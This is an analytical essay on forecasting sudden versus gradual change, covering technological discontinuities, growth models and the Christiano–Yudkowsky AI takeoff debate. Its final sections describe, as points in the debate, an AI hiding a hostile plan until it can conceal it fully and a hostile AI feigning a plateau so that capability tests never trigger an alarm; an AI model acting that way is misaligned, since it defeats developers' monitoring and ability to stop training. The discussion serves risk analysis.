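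For example, suppose a trader sells an option to buy a share for $100 in three months, when the share costs $100 and its volatility is 20% a year. Ignoring interest, the Black-Scholes formula values the option at $3.99, and the seller hedges by holding 0.52 shares. If the price jumps to $90, the seller loses $5.20 on the shares and gains $3.28 because the option is now worth less, for a net loss of $1.92. A jump to $110 causes a loss of $1.77. But if the price slides quickly to $90 and the seller adjusts the hedge after every $1 move, the total loss is only about 18 cents. If the seller adjusts it after every ten-cent move, the loss is about 2 cents.

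Holding a different number of shares wouldn't solve the problem, because the option's value follows a curve as the share price changes, while the shareholding's value follows a straight line. The two values can stay close over small price moves but not across jumps of different sizes.

Merton also showed that the seller's hedged position would earn slightly more than its long-run average most of the time, and once in a while lose a large amount in a jump. Quiet periods therefore make selling options look more profitable than it is. The seller can reduce this risk by selling options on many companies. If jumps come from news about single companies, only a few shares will jump at a time, and the losses will average out to a predictable cost. This fails if all the shares jump together, and Merton knew of no studies of how closely jumps in single shares were related to the market as a whole.

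For the Black-Scholes theory, it matters whether the price can move far between trades. He thought it would be pedantic to reject the theory merely because nobody can trade continuously.

### Choosing between the two kinds of forecast

Warehouse planners choose forecasting methods based on how a product sells. *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021) describes a scheme for sorting products by the intervals between sales and how much the sales vary in size. Frequent sales are called smooth if they are similar in size and erratic if they vary. Sales at irregular intervals are called intermittent if they are similar in size and lumpy if they vary. A forecaster in another field can ask much the same questions about the timing and size of events, then check whether there would be time to respond.

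1. Estimate how many steps the forecast period will contain, and divide by 1 + c² if they vary in size. With 100 or more, extrapolating the rate should give an error of about 10% or less, provided the rate itself is well known. With fewer than ten, the error will be above 30%, and it is better to forecast the number of events and their size. For a new technology, the number of past jumps in similar technologies gives a first estimate.
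2. Check how much of the past change came from the largest step. If it was a large share, don't rely on the average. Estimate the chance of a step big enough to matter.
3. If small steps and rare large ones both contribute, combine the two forecasts, as Merton did by adding jumps to ordinary price movements. In the example of uneven steps, the small ones add about 1.5 in three years, and there is a 26% chance of at least one further step of about 5. The expected rise of 3 is an unlikely outcome.
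4. If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction by more than the size of an ordinary shock, correct for the latest miss.
5. Estimate the time between the first detectable sign and the damage. If it is shorter than the response time, decide now whether to pay for protection, as if the change were a jump. If it is longer, set up a detector suited to the expected kind of change, and agree in advance on what to do when the alarm sounds.

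## How often has technology jumped, and could the jumps have been foreseen?

The best-known attempt to count past jumps in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers wanted to know how often technologies jump before guessing whether AI would, so they collected records ranging from the heights of pyramids to the energies of particle accelerators.

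The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. For example, a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year might stand at 600 units, then reach 800 five years later because of an invention. It has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years as discontinuities and called those of more than a hundred years "large".

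A true jump doesn't always count as a discontinuity in this sense. If a quantity rises only by jumps of 10, one every ten years, each jump brings ten years of progress after ten years, so the discontinuity is zero.

The size of a jump also depends on how slow the old trend was. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots and counts as 351 years of progress, because the ships that held the previous record had improved slowly. Concorde crossed at 1,035 knots in 1973 but counts as only 19 years, because aircraft had been getting faster for decades.

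### Ten jumps worth more than a century

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions for cases from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, readers hoping for a bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers kept those for which they could find data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. Because they were looking for jumps, they described their results as at most a loose upper bound on how often technology in general jumps.

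AI Impacts also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was a 1,465-year discontinuity in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, mostly because his first voyage was slow and there were few other voyages to compare it with. AI Impacts attributed the jump to causes such as chance and the crew's experience.

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 were both large and clear, and these came from ten events.

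| Event | Year | Record | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
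| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

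On average, a trend had a large, clear discontinuity in about 0.1% of years, but these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of its progress. In a single trend with those figures, a year with a jump would bring about 160 times as much progress as an ordinary year. A forecaster who ignored such jumps would be right in about 99 decades out of 100 but would miss about a seventh of the progress. The other 86% came outside these discontinuities, even though the researchers had picked the trends because they looked jumpy. Particle accelerators, telecommunications bandwidth and the ratings of chess programs had no jumps worth more than ten years of progress.

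Most of the jumps were in features that few people cared about for their own sake. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. The Paris Gun shot shells 25 miles high. The previous record the researchers knew of was about one mile. The gun's main purpose was to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspected such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. Penicillin, which mattered far more, produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis.

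The count also depends on what researchers choose to measure. Four of the ten events involve getting something across the Atlantic, so if they hadn't thought of timing Atlantic crossings, they would have found only six.

### A jump or the start of a steeper trend?

Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress.

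Some of the pattern is probably an artifact of infrequent measurement. If a quantity has been rising by 1 a year and speeds up to 20 a year, without any break in its level, someone who next measures it after five years finds 100 years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of 95 years. Someone who measures it every month finds 20 months of progress in the first month, which is far too little to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts generally waited for a third measurement of faster progress before treating it as a new trend, so a change of slope in a sparse record would usually show up first as a jump.

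Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built anything taller. Shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern*, which never filled its holds and lost money for years. At least 14 of the 20 trends with discontinuities also had a sharp change of rate, but those trends averaged more than four discontinuities each, so the chance that any particular jump marks the start of a faster trend is probably lower than Grace's figures suggest.

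### Jumps that vanish on another curve

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the model of expected growth, and the clearest example is the British navy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. Their tonnage shows 11 discontinuities of ten years or more if the expected trend is a straight line followed by an exponential, but none if it is a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date.

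In the researchers' hyperbola, 1/tonnage³ falls by the same amount each year, and tonnage becomes infinite when that number reaches zero. We can test how well this works by drawing an exponential curve and such a hyperbola through just two ships, the *Royal Sovereign* of 1701 (1,883 tons) and the *Hibernia* of 1804 (2,530 tons), and extending both curves.

| Ship | Actual tonnage | Exponential | Hyperbola |
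|---|---|---|---|
| *Queen*, 1839 | 3,104 | 2,797 | 3,155 |
| *Duke of Wellington*, 1853 | 3,759 | 2,912 | 3,692 |
| *Victoria*, 1859 | 4,116 | 2,962 | 4,078 |
| *Warrior*, 1860 | 6,039 | 2,971 | 4,160 |

For half a century the hyperbola is never off by more than 2%, while the exponential falls increasingly short. A forecaster using the exponential would have been surprised by one ship after another, while a forecaster using the hyperbola would have seen the same tonnages as a continuation of the trend.

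The hyperbola's success near the end is much less impressive. AI Impacts' version rises to infinity in about 1869, which ship size did not do, and no ship can be more years early than the time left until then. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, is a 416-year discontinuity on the exponential trend and an 11-year one on the hyperbola, but a far larger ship launched that year would also have been about 11 years early. AI Impacts pointed out this limit and had no explanation for why ships should follow such a curve. Its researchers also chose the curve after seeing the whole record, much as Perron chose his break dates for the American economy.

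Even so, later data can show which forecasts were better, so the choice of curve isn't arbitrary. The *Warrior* far exceeded the forecasts from both curves, but a better reason to call it a break with the past is that it was one of the first two armoured warships with an iron hull, at a time when builders were reaching the limits of wood.

### Watching the hidden trend

The 1919 flight looks sudden only because the record leaves out planes that couldn't cross the ocean. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, and nobody would have counted a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a crossing was about 1,600 miles. By the time planes had that range, they had been gaining speed for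 16 years.

A rough model shows how the delay created the jump. It assumes that the best ship did 26 knots, that ships had been gaining a quarter of a knot a year, and that planes started at 26 knots in 1903 and gained 5 knots a year. If the ocean had been narrow enough for planes to cross in 1909, they would have beaten the ships by 30 knots, or 120 years of ship progress. By 1919, when planes could cross the Atlantic, the gap was 80 knots, or 320 years. Range and speed both improved gradually, but the record jumped when range passed a threshold, much as a lake's ecosystem can collapse when a slow change passes a critical point.

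For the intercontinental missile, anyone with a little physics could have calculated the minimum size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is v/√2, so

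horizontal speed = √(gR/2)

A missile had to travel at about 6,900 knots to reach a target 1,600 miles away, many times the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first missile would have avoided a discontinuity of a hundred years only at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

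Grace concluded that someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes "could plausibly have predicted the discontinuity". That seems right about the size of the jump, but its date would have been harder to predict because it depended on how long the rocket trend continued. Grace didn't name anyone who had made the forecast. We would also want to know how many other hidden trends seemed to be heading for a threshold but stalled, since a list of famous jumps leaves those out.

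The transatlantic telegraph shows how long a foreseeable jump can be delayed. Telegraphs already worked on land, so in 1857 a forecaster could have predicted that the first working cable would cut the time for a short message from over a week to hours or less. But attempts to lay one kept failing, and their timing depended heavily on the money and persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field. The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. That cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later. A newspaper owner who saw the 1858 cable break the record for sending a short message across the Atlantic therefore had eight years to prepare for a usable service.

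### No weak bombs to watch

Nuclear weapons are harder to fit into this account. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Extrapolating from earlier explosives would have given no hint of this, and there were no earlier, weaker atomic bombs whose power gradually approached that of TNT.

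Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offered two reasons for the jump to nuclear weapons. The first is that nuclear fuels store far more energy than chemical ones. On the list she used, the most energy-dense chemical fuel, hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, while the least energy-dense nuclear fuel, tritium, stores more than 580,000. The second is that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb with less than that fails to explode, rather than producing a weaker explosion.

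A reader objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium would fizzle. This is true, but the Davy Crockett weighed less than 40 kilograms, so it was more than 200 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The objection weakens the claim about total power much more than the claim about power per kilogram.

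There were some signs that an atomic bomb was coming, though not in the history of explosives. Physicists could work out how much energy fission would release by comparing the mass of a uranium atom with the masses of its fragments. By Grace's account, most physicists thought a bomb plausible only from about 1939, six years before the first one exploded. After that, the quantity to watch was the stock of enriched uranium and plutonium, which grew gradually towards the amount needed for a bomb. Almost nobody could track it except officials inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme.

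Nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that a nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding development. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

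The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that nuclear and conventional explosives cost about the same per ton at first, but in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* he still thought the case for a discontinuity was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. He estimated that the bomb took about four years to develop and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives, at a time when the world economy took 20 years to double. One commenter thought cost per ton was the wrong measure, because a single mission could now destroy a city, which had previously taken a whole bombing campaign. That change mattered more than cost to a city's air defences, since letting one plane through had become a catastrophe.

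### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid its selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged each one after some quick reading, and thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of them big, including printing, aviation, radar and transistors.

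That makes 24%, but Sempere guessed that only a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves four out of 50, which he rounded to about 10%. Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. From this he estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, and so technologies in general have about a 0.1% chance each year.

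AI Impacts also arrived at 0.1%, but the agreement is only partly reassuring, because AI Impacts' trends were supposed to be unusually jumpy and a fairer sample should have given a lower figure. Sempere's result also depends on his guess of a third. The guess has a little support, since AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies he called big and found large, clear discontinuities in three. The average of 88 years is probably too short, because it leaves out technologies whose first big jump hasn't happened yet. Sempere also acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them.

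The two methods treat poor data differently, as the case of printing shows. Sempere counted it as a big discontinuity on general historical grounds. AI Impacts had figures for book production only every 50 or 100 years, and these were so uneven that the press didn't stand out. The figures did show a change of slope, from production doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Sempere complained that requiring a clear trend excludes real jumps that lack good records, which is a fair criticism of any count based on old data.

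Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless, because anyone who searches enough archives can find a continuous path to any invention. This goes too far, since Sempere classed radar as a discontinuity for its fast progress even though it went through several steadily improving versions during the Second World War. But the critic also asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. Both counts measure when the world's best technology improved, and a smooth trend in foreign shipyards doesn't warn a government that has never seen a foreign ship. That government's decisions depend more on when it first sees one and how quickly it can respond.

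### Was the Industrial Revolution an event?

As with the *Warrior*, whether the Industrial Revolution was a jump depends on the choice of curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world output as a succession of hunting, farming and industry, each with a steady growth rate about a hundred times that of the one before. In this account, the Industrial Revolution was the change from the farming rate to the industrial rate.

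In the simplest version of the model, total output is a sum of exponentials, and the faster one is present from the start but too small to notice. If the old mode grows at a rate g₁ and the new one at g₂, the new mode's share of output follows a logistic curve with a width τ of 1/(g₂ − g₁). The overall growth rate is the average of g₁ and g₂ weighted by the modes' shares, so it follows the same curve. The new mode's share takes 4.4/(g₂ − g₁) to rise from 10% to 90%, which is about 6.4 of the new mode's doubling times if it grows a hundred times faster than the old one.

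A growth mode that doubles output every ten years would therefore take over in about 64 years, and one that doubles it every ten days in about 64 days. These would be the same phenomenon on two timescales, but only the slower takeover would give a parliament time to pass laws. Hanson thought the transition to industry had been smoother than the transition to farming, because industry complemented farming rather than replacing it.

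Others have seen a single accelerating curve. Kremer (1993) used population figures going back a million years and argued that more people have more ideas, which in turn allow more people to live. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a similar idea to world output since 10,000 BC. If y is output and s and B are positive constants, then

growth rate of y = s y^B

A larger economy therefore grows faster. Solving the equation gives a growth rate at time t of 1/(B(T − t)), where T is the date when output becomes infinite. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about 32% of the time remaining before T. His median estimate for T was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. When he plotted output against years before 2047 on logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared only as "gentle ripples" on a straight line.

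Roodman took the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast. An earlier curve of this kind has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population growth and, apparently as a joke, projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has roughly halved since. As a reader commented on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Kremer's simple relationship had broken down long before that, when people stopped turning higher incomes into more children.

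Roodman's own test also counts against treating the Industrial Revolution as a minor fluctuation in a longer trend. He added random shocks to the equation, fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he repeated this with later starting points, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three such results in a row would occur by chance in only about 1% of records with 14 data points, the number in his. He concluded that growth in the 19th century had probably departed from the earlier pattern, and that growth since 1990 had been slower than his model predicted.

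In a 2020 essay, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubted that the early data could support such a curve. He argued that estimates of ancient population are close to guesswork and can't show whether growth sped up steadily or stayed slow until the Industrial Revolution. Without those estimates, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the Industrial Revolution itself, which a single break in the trend explains as well as the curve does.

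Roodman's series supports this. His figure for 10,000 BC is an estimate of four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and his next figure is for 5,000 years later. He quoted a standard source of population estimates, which says its numbers weren't just pulled out of the sky, then adds, "Well, not often." Hanson's growth modes have the same weakness because his series also relies on estimates of prehistoric population. The weakness matters less for the claim that growth sped up a great deal after 1700, because the records for that period are better.

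The competing accounts give very different forecasts. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, described the conventional one, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century.

| Account | World output in 2037, relative to 2027 | What to expect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Growth settles at 2.5% a year | 1.3 times | Steady or slowing growth |
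| A sequence of growth modes | Steady growth, unless a new mode begins | Little sign in total output until the new mode is large |
| One accelerating curve | 3.5 times | Growth that is already speeding up |

Hanson suggested, on evidence he called weak, that a new growth mode might appear within a century and double output in days. Ten years of steady growth would be weak evidence against that suggestion but strong evidence against Roodman's equation, in which growth accelerates. Under that equation, growth should have risen from about 4% a year in 2000 to 6.5% in 2019. Output doubled over those 19 years, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year.

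Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) offers an explanation that fits both the long acceleration of growth and its steadiness over the past 150 years in the richest countries. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. Growth stopped accelerating when richer families began to have fewer children. If this is right, forecasters looking for the next change would do better to track whether extra output has again begun to produce extra workers, which could now be machines, than to track total output.

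## Why do people disagree about sudden jumps in AI?

If machines begin to do the work of people, including research, economic growth could accelerate again. AI researchers have argued for years about how much warning we would see in the economy. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano called his scenario a "slow takeoff", although growth would be faster than at any time in economic history.

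Christiano expects gradual progress because people work on whatever pays. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half the money would probably have paid for a weaker AI that could still transform the economy, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Somebody would have built that one first, and for the same reason somebody would have built an even weaker one before it. The Wright brothers could surprise the world because few people were working on aeroplanes, since the first ones were nearly worthless. By the time aircraft mattered economically, a whole industry was improving them. Christiano thought in 2021 that AI was already such an industry.

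His prediction could fail even if no curve has a break. On Roodman's accelerating curve for world output, it comes true easily, since the four-year doubling ends more than five years before the one-year doubling begins. But suppose output grows by 3% a year until a new growth mode of the kind Hanson described appears, and this new mode doubles every month. Its share of output would rise from 10% to 90% along a smooth S-curve in about six months. Output would then double within a year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period.

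### Smooth physics, abrupt results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, went through Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then debated it with him. He agreed that weaker systems would come first, but he didn't think this would make the change gradual for people. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining chain reaction, there was a reactor that could almost do so.

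Yudkowsky thought that AI systems that improve AI systems would have a threshold like the one in a nuclear chain reaction, where a small change can have a very large effect. Suppose each neutron produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. If k is below 1, one neutron leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself. This is 500 when k is 0.998 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k is 1.001, the chain can grow without limit, and the average number of neutrons in a single generation reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 generations and about 480 million after 20,000. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap between the two might be a month or an hour.

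He also used the attacks of September 11, 2001, as an example. Terrorists flew large planes into buildings and killed 3,000 people without anyone first having to fly a small plane into a building and kill 100. Even if someone had, he argued, the world would not have responded with a smaller version of what it did after September 11. He wrote that physics is continuous but doesn't always produce things that "look smooth to a human brain".

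The September 11 example shows that abrupt events are possible, which Christiano hadn't denied. But terrorists are a poor guide to an industry, because they can't make money from a partial attack and have good reason to hide their preparations. AI would resemble September 11 only if weaker systems earned little or hid what they could do.

Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow adoption would probably hold back the economic effects of weaker systems, as they already hold back house building and new medicines. But an AI that could hide only 95% of a hostile plan would have a reason to wait until it could hide all of it, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. He therefore expected world growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He predicted smoother growth before the catastrophe than his opponent did.

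They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of a human brain, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky thought the case still showed that a small change in design can bring a wide range of new abilities. Both points seem right. Engineers will look for useful intermediate designs to sell, but those designs may not exist.

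Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and thought it mattered for where people put their effort. In a fast takeoff, one team would control the process, so getting the technical details right beforehand would be most important. In a slow takeoff, building the capacity to influence governments and companies would be more useful.

### What could each side have said in advance?

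Yudkowsky wrote that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, "is just a Thing That Happens" and not part of a great trend. He added that if anyone survived it, somebody would probably fit a hyperbola to the whole record, including the last three years, and announce that the trend had never been broken. AI Impacts' hyperbola for British warships shows that fitting a curve afterwards in this way is a real danger.

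But a forecaster who predicts only that there will be surprises can also claim success after any surprise. To avoid being accused of hindsight, someone who expects gradual change has to say beforehand which quantity will follow which curve, and with how much error. Someone who expects jumps has to name an outcome that the other side thinks unlikely and give it a clearly higher probability. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated past surprises as evidence for his own view without offering such predictions.

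Yudkowsky allowed that some trends can support forecasts. The trend has to be steady, people have to know what a given level on the graph means in practice, and that level has to be only a short way past the existing data, compared with the length of the record.

The game of Go nearly meets these conditions. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is a unit of the handicap given to a weaker player, and Christiano could point to a graph of this drawn in 2014. DeepMind's program AlphaGo then beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky suspected that stones had been picked in hindsight to make the victory look predictable, and he preferred Elo ratings, which are based on game results. Christiano calculated that AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, while earlier progress had been about 200 points a year. At that earlier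 rate, the gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, so it came about 11 years early.

Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power used during games. His estimate of the jump rose from about six years to about ten during the conversation, which is on the border of what AI Impacts would call a discontinuity. He still didn't think it was a big jump for a field that few people had invested in before DeepMind. The trend had been on record beforehand, and the program clearly broke it. This didn't settle the argument, because neither of them had said in advance how large a jump would count against his view.

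Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one test, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. If an observer trusted them equally beforehand and treated these as exact figures, a gold medal would lead the observer to give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. A failure would favor Christiano by only about 10%, because he had given it a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

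Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI described its methods as general-purpose and not designed for the contest.

The medal is weaker evidence of a jump in ability. As Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out, both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If one more of the six had been difficult, the same models might have missed gold. The medal was an event that depended partly on the choice of problems, while the models' ability could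 have been following a trend.

Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that the change should be smaller if the AI failed on the hardest problems. This implies he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a fast takeoff was coming as if it was not. But he also warned that people would learn little from the bet about whether progress is continuous, since few had invested in proving theorems by machine and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The bet tested his confidence that a gold medal was years away, which turned out to be too high.

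A bet on the main question is harder to arrange. Yudkowsky listed outcomes that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano said he didn't expect a training run that expensive until after people had faced the main risks, but he offered to bet on growth. But if Yudkowsky were right about growth, he could collect his winnings only when the end of the world was close.

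### A new system on a steeper curve

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares thought the word "discontinuity" misdescribed their view. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he accepted that each AI system may improve along a fairly smooth curve. He wanted to know whether most progress comes from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems that start on much steeper ones.

Planes had been improving faster than ships for years before they crossed the Atlantic in 1919 and entered the record of crossing speeds. A new AI design could follow the same pattern within weeks. Suppose the best existing system scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while a new one starts at zero and gains 10 points a day. If its developers announce it after 30 days, it will score 300, which the old trend would have taken about 20 years to reach.

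Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that this was what she normally meant by a discontinuity, one system doing much better than the one before it. She didn't see why a jump during training would matter unless it had that result. So she and Soares largely agreed about what to look for, and the open question was how often new designs start on such steep curves. Christiano's argument bears on this, because in a crowded field somebody is likely to have already tried a worse version of the new design. The argument is weaker if the new design comes from a small group working on something others have ignored.

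### Why a steep slope is not a cliff

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thought that such disagreements came from something more basic than different growth forecasts. His 2022 essay *Continuity Assumptions* distinguished steep slopes, where progress is fast but continuous, from cliffs, where it jumps. People who expect a cliff tend to divide AI systems into weak ones, which can't kill anyone but also can't help with alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit argued that on a slope there must also be systems in between, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it.

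He thought that developers who keep testing a model for deception during training should catch it deceiving clumsily before it learns to deceive well. They can then stop training, try out remedies and show other people the evidence. He also thought they might use a system about as capable as themselves to help align the next one. If AI capabilities jumped suddenly, developers would see the first sign of trouble only after the jump.

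Kulveit didn't claim that continuity makes AI safe, since people might align every system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. He suspected that beliefs about continuity come more from how people do mathematics than from observations of the world. That would help explain why Christiano and Yudkowsky had moved only a little closer to agreement after years of debate.

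One reader of *Continuity Assumptions* objected that nobody builds a system for every point along the capability curve. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to the much more capable GPT-3 in one step, so the difference between gradual and sudden progress seemed to be one of degree. Kulveit's argument still holds if developers test a model during its training and not only when it is finished. But continuity alone isn't enough for the argument, because a continuous curve can stay almost flat for 23 hours and then do all its rising in the last minute.

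Another reader suggested a better condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast ability can rise. If ability never rises by more than L points an hour, developers test every Δ hours, and stopping takes R hours, then ability can rise by at most L(Δ + R) points after it passes the alarm level, so developers need a safety margin of that size.

### From preschool to superintelligence in a day

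A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked whether it would matter in practice if an AI went from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence continuously over 24 hours instead of in a jump. Kulveit said it would. A system that could learn so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the world would already look different. The developers could also slow or stop the training if they were watching closely enough.

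The commenter then described a case with no predecessors, in which someone thinks of a radically new algorithm tomorrow and starts training it. The system reaches preschool level in the first 24 hours and superintelligence in the next 24. Kulveit answered that going past human level would still be the developers' choice, and that they might have good monitoring in place because a smaller AI disaster had already frightened people.

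To check this with the formula, we can score preschool level as 0 and superintelligence as 100, assume a steady rise over 24 hours, and set an alarm at 40.

| Time between tests | Time needed to stop | Highest possible score when training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 40.1 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 48 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 90 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 100 |

The continuous version is very different from a jump if there is an automatic stop, but it might as well be a jump if the decision to stop is up to a committee that meets twice a day. Another commenter thought the two become equivalent once the change is faster than the observer's OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

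The table assumes that the tests measure the AI's real ability. A third commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might pretend to level off at about human level until it was much stronger. Its ability would still rise continuously, but its scores would stay flat and never set off the alarm.

Stopping also takes much less time than solving the problem that made it necessary. The first commenter expected the change to take a year or two, and thought that having that long would help very little, because the safety problems would take longer to solve and competition would rule out a pause. The commenter thought 30 years would make the situation completely different. Kulveit was more hopeful about stopping, since people might become alarmed when AI became good at manipulating them, which could happen before it reached human level in everything else. This part of their disagreement is about companies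 and governments, so measuring the curve could not settle it. For example, if a developer's nearest competitor is six months behind and won't stop, a pause of more than six months gives up the lead.

### Calendar time and training effort

Kulveit's argument for pausing relies on a distinction he made near the end of his essay, between progress over calendar time and progress over the effort spent on learning. During a pause, time passes without further training. Kulveit made the distinction because language models seemed to gain some abilities in jumps. He thought jumps like AlphaGo's would look much smaller if plotted against learning effort.

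Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its developers increase the training effort tenfold. If they take five years to do this, the score rises by an average of 2 points a year. If they then increase the effort 1,000-fold the next year, the score rises by 30 points, which would have taken 15 years at the old rate. On a graph of score against the logarithm of training effort, all the results lie on one straight line.

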